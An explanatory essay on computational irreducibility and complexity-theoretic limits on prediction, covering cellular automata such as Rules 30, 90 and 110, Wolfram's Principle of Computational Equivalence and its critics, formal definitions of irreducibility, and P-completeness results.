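# Computational irreducibility and complexity-theoretic limits on prediction

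## What does it mean for a process to have no shortcut?

A process is computationally irreducible when it has no shortcut, meaning no method that gives its state after n steps with substantially less work than simulating the steps one by one. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea in the 1980s and has since argued that such processes are common in nature. Astronomers have a shortcut for an idealised planet orbiting a star, because a formula gives its position a million years from now without simulating the orbit. Computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, approaches the same subject differently. Its theorems cover planning, games and logic puzzles as well as physical processes.

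### Two rules that look alike

The clearest examples come from cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells in which one fixed rule sets each cell's next value from the present values of nearby cells. In the simplest kind, the cells form an endless row, each cell is white (0) or black (1), and its next value depends only on its own present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 256 such rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

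Under Rule 90, the new cell is left XOR right, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Under Rule 30, the new cell is left XOR (centre OR right), where OR gives 1 when at least one input is 1. From a single black cell the first rows are these:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
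| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

As more rows are added, Rule 90 produces triangles nested inside triangles. Rule 30 keeps some order along its left edge, but the column running down from the starting cell looks like coin tosses: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1.

Suppose somebody wants the colour of the cell 40 places to the right of the centre at step 1,000. Simulating either rule will find it. The pattern widens by two cells a step, so filling in every row takes about a million cell updates.

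Rule 90 requires far less computation. A black cell passes its colour to the two cells diagonally below it, and two copies that land on the same cell cancel, because 1 XOR 1 is 0. A cell is therefore black exactly when an odd number of paths lead down to it from the starting cell. A path that ends x places to the right after t steps must contain (t+x)/2 moves to the right, so the number of such paths is the binomial coefficient C(t, (t+x)/2). The cell's colour is this number modulo 2 (the remainder on division by 2), which is the formula Wolfram gives in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). When t+x is odd, no path reaches the cell, and it is white.

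For the cell in question the coefficient is C(1000, 520), a number about 300 digits long. Only its parity matters, though, and there is an old trick for that, which Wolfram traces to Édouard Lucas in 1877, among others. Binomial coefficients are the coefficients of (1+z)^t. Modulo 2, (1+z)² = 1 + 2z + z² is just 1 + z². Squaring again gives (1+z)^4 = 1 + z^4, and the same happens at every power of two. Since 1,000 = 512+256+128+64+32+8,

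(1+z)^1000 = (1+z^512)(1+z^256)(1+z^128)(1+z^64)(1+z^32)(1+z^8), modulo 2.

The term z^520 appears once in this product, because 512 + 8 is the only way to make 520 from the exponents in its factors, so the cell is black. In general, C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. The cell at position 42 is white because (1,000 + 42)/2 = 521 = 512 + 8 + 1, and 1,000 ends in 0 in binary.

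This requires comparing only ten binary digits. At step one billion, it would require comparing 30 digits, while the simulation would require roughly 10^18 cell updates.

The shortcut does not depend on starting from one black cell. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) analyses a closely related rule, Rule 102, in which each cell becomes the XOR of itself and its right neighbour. When T is a power of two, a cell's value after T steps is the XOR of two cells in the starting row, the one in the same position and the one T places to its right. For T = 1,024, step-by-step simulation takes T(T+1)/2 = 524,800 updates. The short program reads those two cells and combines them, and it spends most of its steps moving from one to the other.

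Nobody knows a comparable formula for Rule 30. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram identifies the source of the difficulty by writing the rule as arithmetic. If p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells, the new cell is p + q + r + qr modulo 2. Without the product qr, this would be Rule 150, which has shortcuts much like Rule 90's. The product means that the effect of two black cells is not the sum of their separate effects, so counting paths doesn't work.

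The product alone does not prevent an exact formula. Rule 22, which turns a cell black when exactly one of the three cells above it is black, also contains a product, yet *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves an exact formula for its pattern from a single black cell. Whether a similar formula exists for Rule 30 is an open question.

Little has been ruled out so far for Rule 30. A machine with two internal states could run the digit test for Rule 90, reading the digits of t and k in pairs and noting whether the test has failed yet. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) examines the first 131,072 cells of Rule 30's centre column and shows that a machine of this kind, reading the step number from its last binary digit to its first, would need at least 8,191 states to produce the column. A larger machine, or another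 sort of program, might still do it. No one has found a formula for Rule 30, but the lack of one has not been proved to be unavoidable.

The word "substantially" in the definition also matters, because small savings are nearly always possible. Applying a rule to itself k times yields a bigger rule that jumps k steps, and *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (2024) uses this to speed up every one-dimensional automaton. But the bigger rule depends on 2k+1 cells, so its table has 2^(2k+1) entries, which is 2,048 for a jump of five steps and about two million for ten. The table soon takes more work to build than it saves. Wolfram accepts that Rule 30's centre column can be computed in somewhat fewer than the n² updates of plain simulation. His prize question is whether the nth cell can be computed in fewer than about n operations, whereas Rule 90's formula needs about log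 n.

### Missing data, growing errors and cost

Prediction fails for several reasons that people often conflate. The forecaster may lack the starting data, as with a shuffled deck lying face down. Or the data may be slightly imprecise, and the process may magnify the error until the forecast is worthless. This is chaos, and it is why weather forecasts lose their accuracy within a couple of weeks. Or the forecaster may know the rule and the starting state exactly but still face too much computation. Computational irreducibility concerns only this last case. Wolfram makes the same distinction. He says chaos theory showed that complete predictions need complete initial conditions, whereas under irreducibility even someone who had them would still have to do the computation.

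The two rules show that chaos is separate from computational difficulty. Both are left permutive, a property that *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) uses. When the centre and right cells are held fixed, changing the left cell always changes the result, so a single wrong cell in the starting row sends an error to the right, one cell per step, for ever. Under Rule 90, that one wrong cell makes 64 cells wrong at step 1,000 and 1,024 cells wrong at step 1,023. Rule 90 is therefore highly sensitive to errors, but it is trivial to predict from exact data. Rule 30 started from a single black cell involves no uncertainty, yet the only known way to learn its distant future is to do more or less all the computation.

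The remedies differ as well. Better instruments help against missing data, and for a while against chaos. Against cost they do nothing.

### How to count the cost

Complexity theorists count elementary operations rather than seconds, which depend on the machine, and ask how the count grows with the size of the input. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* credits Alan Cobham with arguing in 1965 that this growth is a property of the problem itself. Theorists usually draw the line between polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, and exponential growth, such as 2^n. The course notes *Complexity* compare two algorithms that take n² and 2^n seconds. At n = 10, they take 100 and 1,024 seconds. At n = 50, the first takes about 42 minutes and the second about 36 million years. Theorists call a problem intractable if it can be solved in principle but they have proved,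 or only believe, that the time needed grows faster than any polynomial.

An algorithm can take far more steps on one input than on another of the same size. Its worst case is the number of steps it takes on the hardest input of a given size, and its average case is the average number it takes on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For example, a simple version of quicksort, a common sorting method, takes the first item of a list, puts smaller items before it and larger ones after, and repeats this on each part. It makes about 25 million comparisons to sort a million items in random order, but about 500 billion if the items are already in order.

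Theorists group problems into classes by worst-case cost, and cellular automata can illustrate most of them.

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Simulating a row of n cells for n steps takes about n² updates, so finding the middle cell's final colour is in P for both Rule 30 and Rule 90. A process can therefore be irreducible without being intractable, because simulating it may take only polynomial time even when no faster method exists.

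NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. One such problem is deciding whether any starting row of n cells leads to a given final row in n steps. Running a candidate forward is enough to check it, but there are 2^n candidates. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. The formula "(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)" is true when a and c are true and b is false. Checking that assignment is quick, but a blind search through all assignments doubles in length with each added variable. In 3-SAT, each bracketed clause has at most three literals, which are variables or their negations.

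PSPACE limits memory to a polynomial amount but does not limit time. One problem in PSPACE is whether a cellular automaton on a ring of n cells ever reaches a given row. A computer can simulate the automaton while storing only the current row and a step counter, but there are 2^n possible rows, and the run may visit a large share of them before it repeats. On the rings Wolfram measured, Rule 30 took about 2^(0.63n) steps to repeat, which is tens of millions of steps for 40 cells.

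EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. One example is deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in chess, generalised to an n by n board with no limit on the length of the game. An algorithm can decide this by working backward through every possible position, and the number of positions grows exponentially with the size of the board.

Each class contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME, so at least one class must be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which. The conjecture that P is smaller than NP is still open. Many regard it as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

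Most hardness results rest on reductions. A reduction quickly translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match can be translated into 3-SAT. Each country gets three variables, meaning "red", "green" and "blue". One clause per country requires at least one of its three variables to be true, and one clause for each border and each colour forbids the two countries from both having that colour. The resulting formula can be made true exactly when the map can be coloured, so any fast method for 3-SAT also gives a fast method for colouring maps.

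A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. 3-SAT is complete for NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would put all of NP into P. Running an automaton backward can be just as hard. Condrey cites a 1987 proof by Green that, for a certain nearest-neighbour rule, deciding whether a block of K cells has a predecessor K steps earlier is NP-complete. Esolang's *List of complexity classes* includes the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour among the PSPACE-complete problems. Generalised chess is complete for EXPTIME and therefore provably intractable. These are all worst-case results. A completeness proof guarantees that hard instances exist if the class is hard, but it doesn't show how often they occur in practice.

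Some questions fall outside every class in this list. A type of question is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance of it correctly, however long it runs. Wolfram's example is whether a pattern in a cellular automaton will eventually die out, settle into repetition or grow for ever. In one of his cases, simulating 36 steps is enough to find out. But a pattern that is still changing after a million steps may stop at the next step or never, and for some automata no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting row. The question can be undecidable only because it sets no limit on the number of steps, since a computer can always find the state at a particular step n by simulating n steps.

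These ideas enter the debate on advanced AI because a planner's power seems to depend on foresight. A planner here is any agent that chooses actions by working out their consequences in advance. If much of the world has no shortcut, or if finding good plans is itself intractable, even a vastly more intelligent planner might not see as far ahead as its intelligence would suggest.

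## What did Wolfram claim, and on what evidence?

Wolfram first argued in two short physics papers of 1985 that shortcuts are rare in nature. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he extended the argument to almost every process that looks complicated. He has no general proof. His case depends on computer experiments, on decades of failure to find a formula for Rule 30, and on proofs that some very simple systems are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting state.

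### The 1985 papers

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), Wolfram reasoned that a forecaster can predict a process's outcome before the process reaches it only by doing more sophisticated computations than the process does. But the forecaster's computer is a physical system too. If a finite region holds only a finite amount of information, and information travels at a finite speed, then a universal computer should be able to simulate any physical system, and no physical device can compute anything that a universal computer can't. A process that can act as a universal computer therefore has as much computational power as any machine that might forecast it. Wolfram concluded that no general method can predict such a process except by following its steps.

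For a simple rule such as Rule 90, finding a cell's colour at step t takes about as long as reading the digits of t. Wolfram argued that for a universal automaton it requires simulating about t steps, which takes exponentially longer.

Physicists already knew how to build universal computers out of electric circuits, networks of chemical reactions and gases of hard spheres with obstacles. Wolfram called these constructions "arcane" and accepted that hard problems would be rare if they occurred only in such systems. But he argued that they are common, citing the many systems that scientists study only by simulation or exhaustive search. This is evidence that nobody has found shortcuts, which is weaker than evidence that none exist. He also allowed that some simpler questions about these systems might have quick answers.

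The second paper, *Origins of Randomness in Physical Systems* (1985), is about why deterministic systems look random. The usual explanation is that they magnify noise from outside. Wolfram's simplest example of this doubles a number between 0 and 1 at every step and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this shifts the digits one place to the left, so the process just outputs the digits of its starting number. The output is random if those digits are random, but it repeats forever if the starting number is 1/3.

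Rule 30 produces a pattern that looks random even when it starts from one black cell, so the apparent randomness must come from the rule. Wolfram suggested that turbulence in fluids arises in the same way. He noted that apparently random behaviour repeated almost exactly in some carefully controlled experiments, which is hard to explain if outside noise produced it.

Wolfram defined a sequence as effectively random if no polynomial-time computation can find a short description that generates it. Rule 30's centre column has a short description, namely the rule and one black cell, but he suspected that no polynomial-time computation could recover that description from the column alone. The column had passed the standard statistical tests and contained every possible block of up to 12 cells. He acknowledged that "almost nothing" had been proved about such sequences.

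The same paper describes a sequence for which there is better evidence than for Rule 30 that it is hard to reverse. The sequence consists of the last binary digits of the numbers produced by repeatedly squaring a starting number modulo pq, where p and q are large primes. Working out the starting number from those digits is as hard as factoring pq. No one has linked Rule 30 to a problem like factoring.

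The squaring sequence also shows that apparent randomness and irreducibility are different properties. The sequence seems random to anyone who doesn't know the factors p and q, but someone who knows them can jump ahead in it. After n steps the starting number has been raised to the power 2^n, and they can replace that exponent with its remainder on division by (p−1)(q−1), so the number of multiplications grows only like log n. Rule 30's success in statistical tests is therefore weak evidence that somebody who knows the rule must simulate it.

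### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

*A New Kind of Science* makes a much broader claim. In his Principle of Computational Equivalence, Wolfram proposes that "almost all processes that are not obviously simple can be viewed as computations of ...". He holds that there is essentially one highest level of computational sophistication, and that universal computers reach it along with nearly everything else that does not look simple, even when the underlying rule and starting state are very simple.

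Wolfram argues that irreducibility follows from the Principle. Astronomers can predict where an idealised planet will be without tracing each step of its orbit, because their mathematics is more sophisticated than the planet's motion. If the Principle is true, a forecaster has no such advantage over a process that looks complicated, because the process's computations are already as sophisticated as any a brain or computer can do. The forecaster could then simulate the process but could not systematically find a shortcut to its outcome.

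The Principle's wording makes it hard to test. A critical essay, *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, notes that the book never states the Principle formally. The essay accepts this because the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever any mechanical procedure can, is also stated only in words. But that thesis names an exact kind of machine, and a single mechanical procedure that computed something no Turing machine can would refute it. The Principle relies on "almost all" and "obviously simple", which have no exact meaning. If someone found a shortcut for a complicated-looking process, a defender could call the process a rare exception or decide that it had been simple all along. Wolfram describes the Principle as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition.

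### The survey and the universal machines

Wolfram's evidence began with a survey of the 256 elementary rules in the early 1980s. He sorted cellular automata into four classes by how they behave from random starting rows. In class 1, every cell soon becomes the same colour. In class 2, the row settles into separate patches that stay fixed or repeat. Class 3 rules, such as Rule 30, keep looking random. Class 4 rules, such as Rule 110, produce localised structures that move and collide. In 1985 Wolfram strongly suspected that class 4 rules are generally universal, and he expected most class 3 rules to be irreducible even if they are not universal.

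These classes describe how a rule's output looks. Rule 90 belongs to class 3 because a random row stays random-looking under it, but it has one of the best shortcuts known. Most of the smallest rules don't produce complexity. By Wolfram's count in 2002, only ten of the 256 produce apparent randomness from a single black cell, and those ten are three basic patterns with their mirror images and colour reversals. He was surprised that rules this simple could produce apparent randomness at all.

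Matthew Cook proved in the 1990s, while working for Wolfram, that Rule 110 is universal. Under this rule a cell becomes black if it or its right-hand neighbour is black, unless it and both its neighbours are black. Random rows tend to settle into a background that repeats every 14 cells, and small patterns called gliders travel across it. A glider keeps its shape and speed until it hits another. When two gliders collide, they may pass through each other, vanish or turn into different gliders, depending on their types and timing.

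Cook used the gliders to build a cyclic tag system, a very simple kind of computer. It has a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of blocks, used in rotation. At each step it deletes the first digit of the string. If that digit was 1, it adds the current block to the end, and if it was 0, it adds nothing. With the blocks 01 and 1, the string 110 becomes 1001, then 0011, then 011. With suitable blocks and a suitable starting string, systems like this can imitate any Turing machine. In Cook's construction, stationary gliders hold the string, gliders arriving from the right carry the blocks, and gliders arriving from the left fix newly added digits in place.

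The construction requires exact spacing and endless repeating streams of gliders on both sides, an arrangement that a random row would not contain.

*A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) shows that three trivial, left-right symmetric rules emulate Rule 110 when they alternate along a row. More than 90% of random starting rows settle into this behavior. This supports Wolfram's view that the threshold for universality is low. But those rows are still very unlikely to contain the structures Cook's proof uses, so the result doesn't show that they go on to do anything difficult.

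The other well-known case is a Turing machine, in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols as it switches between internal states. With two states and three symbols, the machine's rule table has six entries with 12 options each, so there are 12^6 = 2,985,984 possible machines. According to Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize*, Wolfram investigated these machines and found 14, all essentially equivalent, that seemed complex enough to be universal. The smallest universal machine known until then had two states and five symbols, and he had found it for the 2002 book. In May 2007 he offered a prize for determining whether the two-state, three-symbol machine was universal. Later that year Wolfram Science announced that Alex Smith, a 20-year-old from Birmingham, England, had proved that it was.

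This is the Principle's best success. Wolfram picked the machine because its behaviour looked complicated, suggested that it might be universal, and was right. The proof, however, requires an infinite starting tape whose pattern never repeats. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt objected that such a tape might supply part of the computation. Smith replied that a process too simple to be universal can write the pattern.

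### The Rule 30 prizes

This approach has not worked for Rule 30, whose pattern has no gliders or other obvious parts to build with, and nobody has proved the rule universal. In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column that grows from a single black cell.

The first question is whether the column ever starts to repeat. It does not in the first billion steps. In 1986 Erica Jen proved that no two columns can both become periodic. Her proof uses the fact that Rule 30 can also be run sideways, because a cell, its right-hand neighbour and the cell's next value determine the left-hand neighbour. Two adjacent columns therefore determine everything to their left. If both repeated, everything to their left would repeat too, which the starting row makes impossible. The argument does not work for a single column. Condrey proved in September 2026 that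 no column can settle permanently on one colour, but it is still possible that a column ends up alternating between black and white.

Even a billion steps are not conclusive, because a column's behaviour can change late. Wolfram found a four-colour rule whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps the same colour for at least a million.

The second question is whether black and white occur equally often in the long run. Among the first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black, which is 25,038 more than half. The number of heads in a billion fair coin flips would typically differ from half by about 16,000, so this count is no reason to suspect a bias.

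The third question, whether finding the nth cell takes at least on the order of n operations, comes closest to computational irreducibility. A solver would receive only the digits of n and could use any method. Establishing this lower bound would require a proof that no faster program exists, whereas producing one such program would refute it.

The known lower and upper bounds are far apart. Just reading n takes about log n operations, and Wolfram says that almost all known lower bounds are arguments of this kind. *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* gives a method that jumps several steps at a time, reducing the n² updates of plain simulation to about n²/log n. This small gain is mostly theoretical, because the method would need a 4.5-petabyte table and about 60 years of running time to overtake a well-optimised ordinary simulation.

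*Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) describes each diagonal of the pattern by a list of terms. Once the list is available, computing any cell on that diagonal takes only about log n operations. But every new cell of the centre column lies on a new diagonal, so it needs a new list, and the measured lists grow from 105 terms to 64,939 over 24 diagonals. Wolfram has also tried to train neural networks to predict the column, without success.

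A yes answer to the third question would not prove that simulation is the fastest method, because another program might still take only n operations where simulation takes n². Wolfram concedes that his choice of n as the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

All three problems were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30* on Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, the site of an independent project working on the first problem. There is no sign that a prize has been awarded since.

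### From universality to unpredictability

A universal system can perform any computation from a suitable starting state, but it can still be easy to predict from other starting states. For example, an automaton could have black and white cells that follow Rule 90 as long as their neighbours are black or white, and several extra colours that follow a universal rule. The automaton is universal, but from any black-and-white row it is as easy to predict as Rule 90.

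This example is artificial, and a defender of Wolfram could reasonably say that nature doesn't build systems that way. But it shows that getting from "universal" to "hard to predict from an ordinary start" requires a further argument. Wolfram agrees that universality alone does not settle what happens from typical simple starting conditions. Under the Principle, which is meant to fill this gap, behaviour that looks complicated usually is. That claim is disputed, and the proofs for Rule 110 and the 2,3 machine do not support it directly, because both rely on carefully prepared starting conditions.

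One of Wolfram's own examples shows that a pattern can look complex and still be easy to predict. He notes that a cellular automaton can generate the successive powers of 3 in base 6, one per row, and that the resulting pattern looks complex. Finding the 50th digit from the right in row one billion takes the automaton about 50 billion cell updates. Repeated squaring, which gives 3^2, 3^4, 3^8 and so on, takes only about 40 multiplications, and only the last 50 digits have to be kept each time. Nobody has found comparable structure in Rule 30, but this automaton would also have looked like a good candidate for irreducibility before anyone noticed the powers of 3. Wolfram suspects that such cases are very rare, but nobody has a way to count them.

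A separate difficulty is that two universal systems can compute the same things at vastly different speeds. Cook's original construction made Rule 110 exponentially slower than the Turing machine it simulated. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods reduced the slowdown to a polynomial in 2006. In the 1985 argument, universal computers count as equal if their running times differ by no more than a polynomial. For Rule 30, a drop from n² operations to n would fit within that tolerance, yet at a million steps it would reduce the work by a factor of a million. So even if all complicated processes are equivalent in Wolfram's sense, some may still have useful shortcuts.

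The argument is also about the number of computational steps rather than elapsed time. Irreducibility rules out skipping steps, but a fast computer can simulate every step of a slow process and still finish long before the process does. Whether a forecast arrives in time also depends on how fast the forecaster's hardware is and how much detail it has to simulate.

### The reviews and the question of priority

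Specialists reviewed the 2002 book harshly. In *Physics Today* that year, the physicist Leo Kadanoff praised its clear exposition of cellular automata but did not find a new kind of science in it, and noted that it lacked comparison with experiment. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, also reviewed it in 2002 and answered some of its questions about computational complexity with standard techniques from the field. He also argued that Wolfram's proposed deterministic model of physics could not be consistent with both special relativity and the measured correlations between entangled particles. If correct, this argument refutes the physics proposal but does not affect computational irreducibility.

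The statistician Cosma Shalizi focused on the book's originality in a review posted in 2005. He judged that its one new result of mathematical importance, the universality of Rule 110, was Cook's. Cook had presented the proof at a conference in 1998, but Wolfram's company took legal action over a confidentiality agreement, and the proceedings appeared without his paper. Cook published the proof in 2004.

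Some of the broader ideas also predate Wolfram. John von Neumann designed a universal cellular automaton around 1950, and Konrad Zuse proposed in the 1960s that the universe itself might be a cellular automaton. John Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton with a very short rule, was known to be universal before Wolfram's 1985 papers. Wolfram's historical notes trace universality and undecidability to the 1930s, but he maintains that people did not see them as relevant to natural science. His strongest claim to originality is therefore the thesis that complicated natural processes are normally irreducible, which is also the least proven of his ideas.

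Wolfram wrote in the book that the Principle would seem far from obvious to people trained in traditional science, but would come to seem almost obvious as discoveries accumulated over the decades. In 2012, he described the hostile reviews as a typical response to a change of paradigm. The 2,3 machine is a discovery of the kind he predicted. But finding more universal machines, however small, would not show that predicting what happens from an ordinary starting state takes a lot of computation. Showing that requires a lower bound on the computation any method would need, and Wolfram has not supplied one even for Rule 30.

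## Has anyone proved that a process cannot be shortcut?

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 or any natural process is computationally irreducible. But theorists have proved lower bounds for problems they built for the purpose. For some simple physical models, they have weaker results that depend on unproved assumptions.

### Defining irreducibility

Proving that a process cannot be shortcut requires an exact definition of what that means. The obvious definition, that no formula gives step n directly, is inexact because "formula" has no exact meaning until someone says which operations it may use, as the physicist Hervé Zwirn points out in *Explaining Emergence* (2023).

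A definition that requires every method to pass through all the earlier states is too strict. A program could run Rule 30 with black and white swapped, then swap them back in the last row. This would save no work, even though the program would never produce the true earlier rows. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, make this objection in a general form. They also reject definitions that measure how much computation a single state contains, because the answer may be one cell's colour, which is a single bit and contains hardly any computation. For any one value of n, the fastest program prints the answer, so the definition has to concern a single program that works for every n.

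Their own definition starts with an enumerating Turing machine, which computes a function f at n by writing f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n) in order, as a step-by-step simulation does. An approximation of such a machine may write other results, r(1) to r(n), as long as a fixed second program can quickly convert each r(i) into f(i). The revised definition in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) allows the conversion at most about T(i)/i steps, where T(i) is the time the best program needs to find f(i). That limit is roughly the average time for one step of the process. A function is strongly irreducible if every program that computes it works through an approximation of this kind for every n. It is irreducible if every program does so for infinitely many n, so a function can still be irreducible if it is trivial to compute at, say, every even n.

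Zwirn proves that no program can compute a strongly irreducible function faster than the best enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. By definition, any program that computes f(n) produces the intermediate results r(1) to r(n) along the way. Adding a step that converts each r(i) into f(i) turns the program into an enumerating machine. The conversions together take at most a constant factor longer than the program itself. The modified program can't be faster than the best enumerating machine, so the original is at most a constant factor faster. The proof assumes that a best program exists. Manuel Blum showed in 1967 that some artificial problems have none, because every program for them can be greatly sped up.

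The theorem is useful only if some function meets the definition, and nobody has proved that any does. In 2011 Zwirn and Delahaye proposed candidates that included Rules 30 and 110, as well as n! and 2^n in decimal, but the last two do not meet the definition because both have shortcuts. An enumerating machine for 2^n has to write every power up to 2^n, which takes on the order of n² digits, whereas repeated squaring with a fast multiplication method takes only slightly more than n steps. The shortcut for n! is to multiply the numbers in pairs, then multiply the products in pairs, and so on. By 2013 Zwirn was using 3^n as an example of a function whose earlier values a program can skip. In 2023 he wrote that it was not yet possible to prove that even one function meets the definition.

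Experiments can find shortcuts but can't rule them out. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, ran every Turing machine of a certain type with two symbols and two or three states on 21 inputs. They gave the outputs to a program that searches for formulas. If a machine had returned 3, 6, 9 and 12 but was still running on the next input, the program could suggest 15 without waiting. If the program found no formula, a formula of a kind it didn't search for might still exist.

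A program can also skip the earlier values without saving much time. Wolfram recounts that until the 1990s, people assumed that finding the nth digit of π required finding all the digits before it. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute a digit without the earlier ones, but the method still takes at least about n operations.

### The time hierarchy theorem

Theorists can prove that some problems take a long time, whatever path a program follows. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. In the version that Zwirn and Delahaye use, there are problems that a two-tape Turing machine can solve in about n² log² n steps but not in n². The argument is easier to follow with a wider gap, between n² and n³:

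1. Any program can be written out as text, and blank padding can make that text as long as desired. A program can therefore receive its own padded text as input.
2. Let D be a program that takes the padded text of a program M, of total length n, and runs M on that same text while a counter runs to n³. If M answers "yes" before the counter runs out, D answers "no". In every other case D answers "yes".
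3. The counter guarantees that D finishes in about n³ steps.
4. Suppose that another program, F, always gave the same answers as D but took only about n² steps. Running F inside D takes longer than running it directly, by a factor that grows only like log n. With enough padding, F would finish before the counter ran out, and D would give the opposite answer to F's. This contradicts the assumption that their answers always match.

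So no possible program can do D's job in n² steps. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumptions. But the problem is contrived, and the argument shows only that each faster program fails on its own padded text, not how often hard inputs occur.

Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor of about log² n. So no general-purpose simulator has a large shortcut for every program, though many individual programs have shortcuts.

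The time hierarchy theorem also limits shortcuts for Rule 110, which can simulate any Turing machine with only a polynomial slowdown. Suppose a program could find a cell's colour T steps ahead, from any starting row, in time polynomial in the length of the row's description and the number of digits in T. A computer could then solve any EXPTIME problem in polynomial time by translating it into a Rule 110 row and using the program to find the result at the end of the run. The theorem implies that P is smaller than EXPTIME, so no such program exists for Rule 110, although one does for Rule 90.

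This confirms part of Wolfram's 1985 argument about universal automata, but it doesn't rule out large shortcuts. According to *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), Rule 110 takes about t² log t steps to simulate t steps of a Turing machine. Because of that slowdown, a method that predicted T steps of Rule 110 in about √T operations, or a trillion steps in about a million operations, would not contradict the theorem. The argument also proves hardness only for engineered starting rows. There is no comparable proof for Rule 110 from a typical random row, for Rule 30 from any row, or for any natural physical process.

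People sometimes claim more than has been proved. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), for example, infers from Rule 110's universality that finding a cell's value in row N requires simulating each step in sequence, but universality doesn't imply this.

### What parallel computers probably cannot do

The best evidence about particular rules concerns parallel computing. NC is the class of problems that a computer with polynomially many processors can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of log n, where n is the size of the input. For example, processors can add a million numbers in only 20 rounds by adding them in pairs. Predicting Rule 90 is also in NC. Every problem in NC is in P, and most theorists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, but nobody has proved it.

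A problem is P-complete if it is in P and a fast parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel algorithm for any P-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in P, and P would equal NC.

Neary and Woods proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006) that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. The input includes t in unary, as a string of t marks, so direct simulation takes time polynomial in the input's length. Their faster version of Cook's construction made the proof possible, since the original would have required exponentially long runs. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) describes Rule 110 as the simplest one-dimensional, nearest-neighbour automaton with a P-complete prediction problem. Wolfram suspects that predicting Rule 30 is outside NC too, but he acknowledges in a note on Wolfram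 Science that there is no known way to prove this for either rule.

Parallel processors help up to a point. Griffeath and Moore note in *Life Without Death is P-complete* that simulating a d-dimensional automaton for t steps takes about t^(d+1) operations on one processor, but only about t rounds on a parallel machine that updates all the cells at once. For a million steps of Rule 110, that means a million rounds instead of about a trillion updates. If P and NC differ, no parallel method can reduce the number of rounds to log t, which is about 20 for a million steps, or even to a fixed power of log t as t grows. A method that takes √t rounds, or a thousand for a million steps, could still exist.

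Cristopher Moore and others have found similar results for models from statistical physics. In *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, Moore and Nordahl (1997) studied two models of a fluid in which particles move along the lines of a grid and collide according to fixed rules. They showed that predicting the particles is as hard as calculating the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. They also showed that no parallel method can predict t steps in substantially fewer than √t rounds, unless parallel computers can speed up every problem in P by a polynomial factor. They conjectured that the true limit is about t rounds, which would mean that no method is much faster than explicit simulation. Moore proved that prediction is also P-complete for an even simpler rule, in which each cell of a grid with three or more dimensions adopts the majority colour among itself and its immediate neighbours.

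All of these are worst-case results, and typical cases can be much easier. In 2000 Moore and the physicist Jonathan Machta studied a growth model in which particles start one at a time from the centre of a cluster, wander at random and stick at the first empty site they reach. Given the particles' paths, predicting the final cluster is complete for a subclass of P that theorists also believe is not contained in NC. But the clusters are nearly round, so Moore and Machta wrote an algorithm that starts with a round cluster and corrects the errors. In their tests the number of parallel rounds grew no faster than a small power of the cluster's size.

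### Partial shortcuts

Turing machines allow small savings much like those from automaton rules that jump several steps at once. A machine can pack several tape symbols into one symbol of a larger alphabet and then do several old steps in each new one. By the linear speed-up theorem, this can reduce the running time by any constant factor, apart from the time needed to read the input. This is one reason definitions of irreducibility ignore constant factors.

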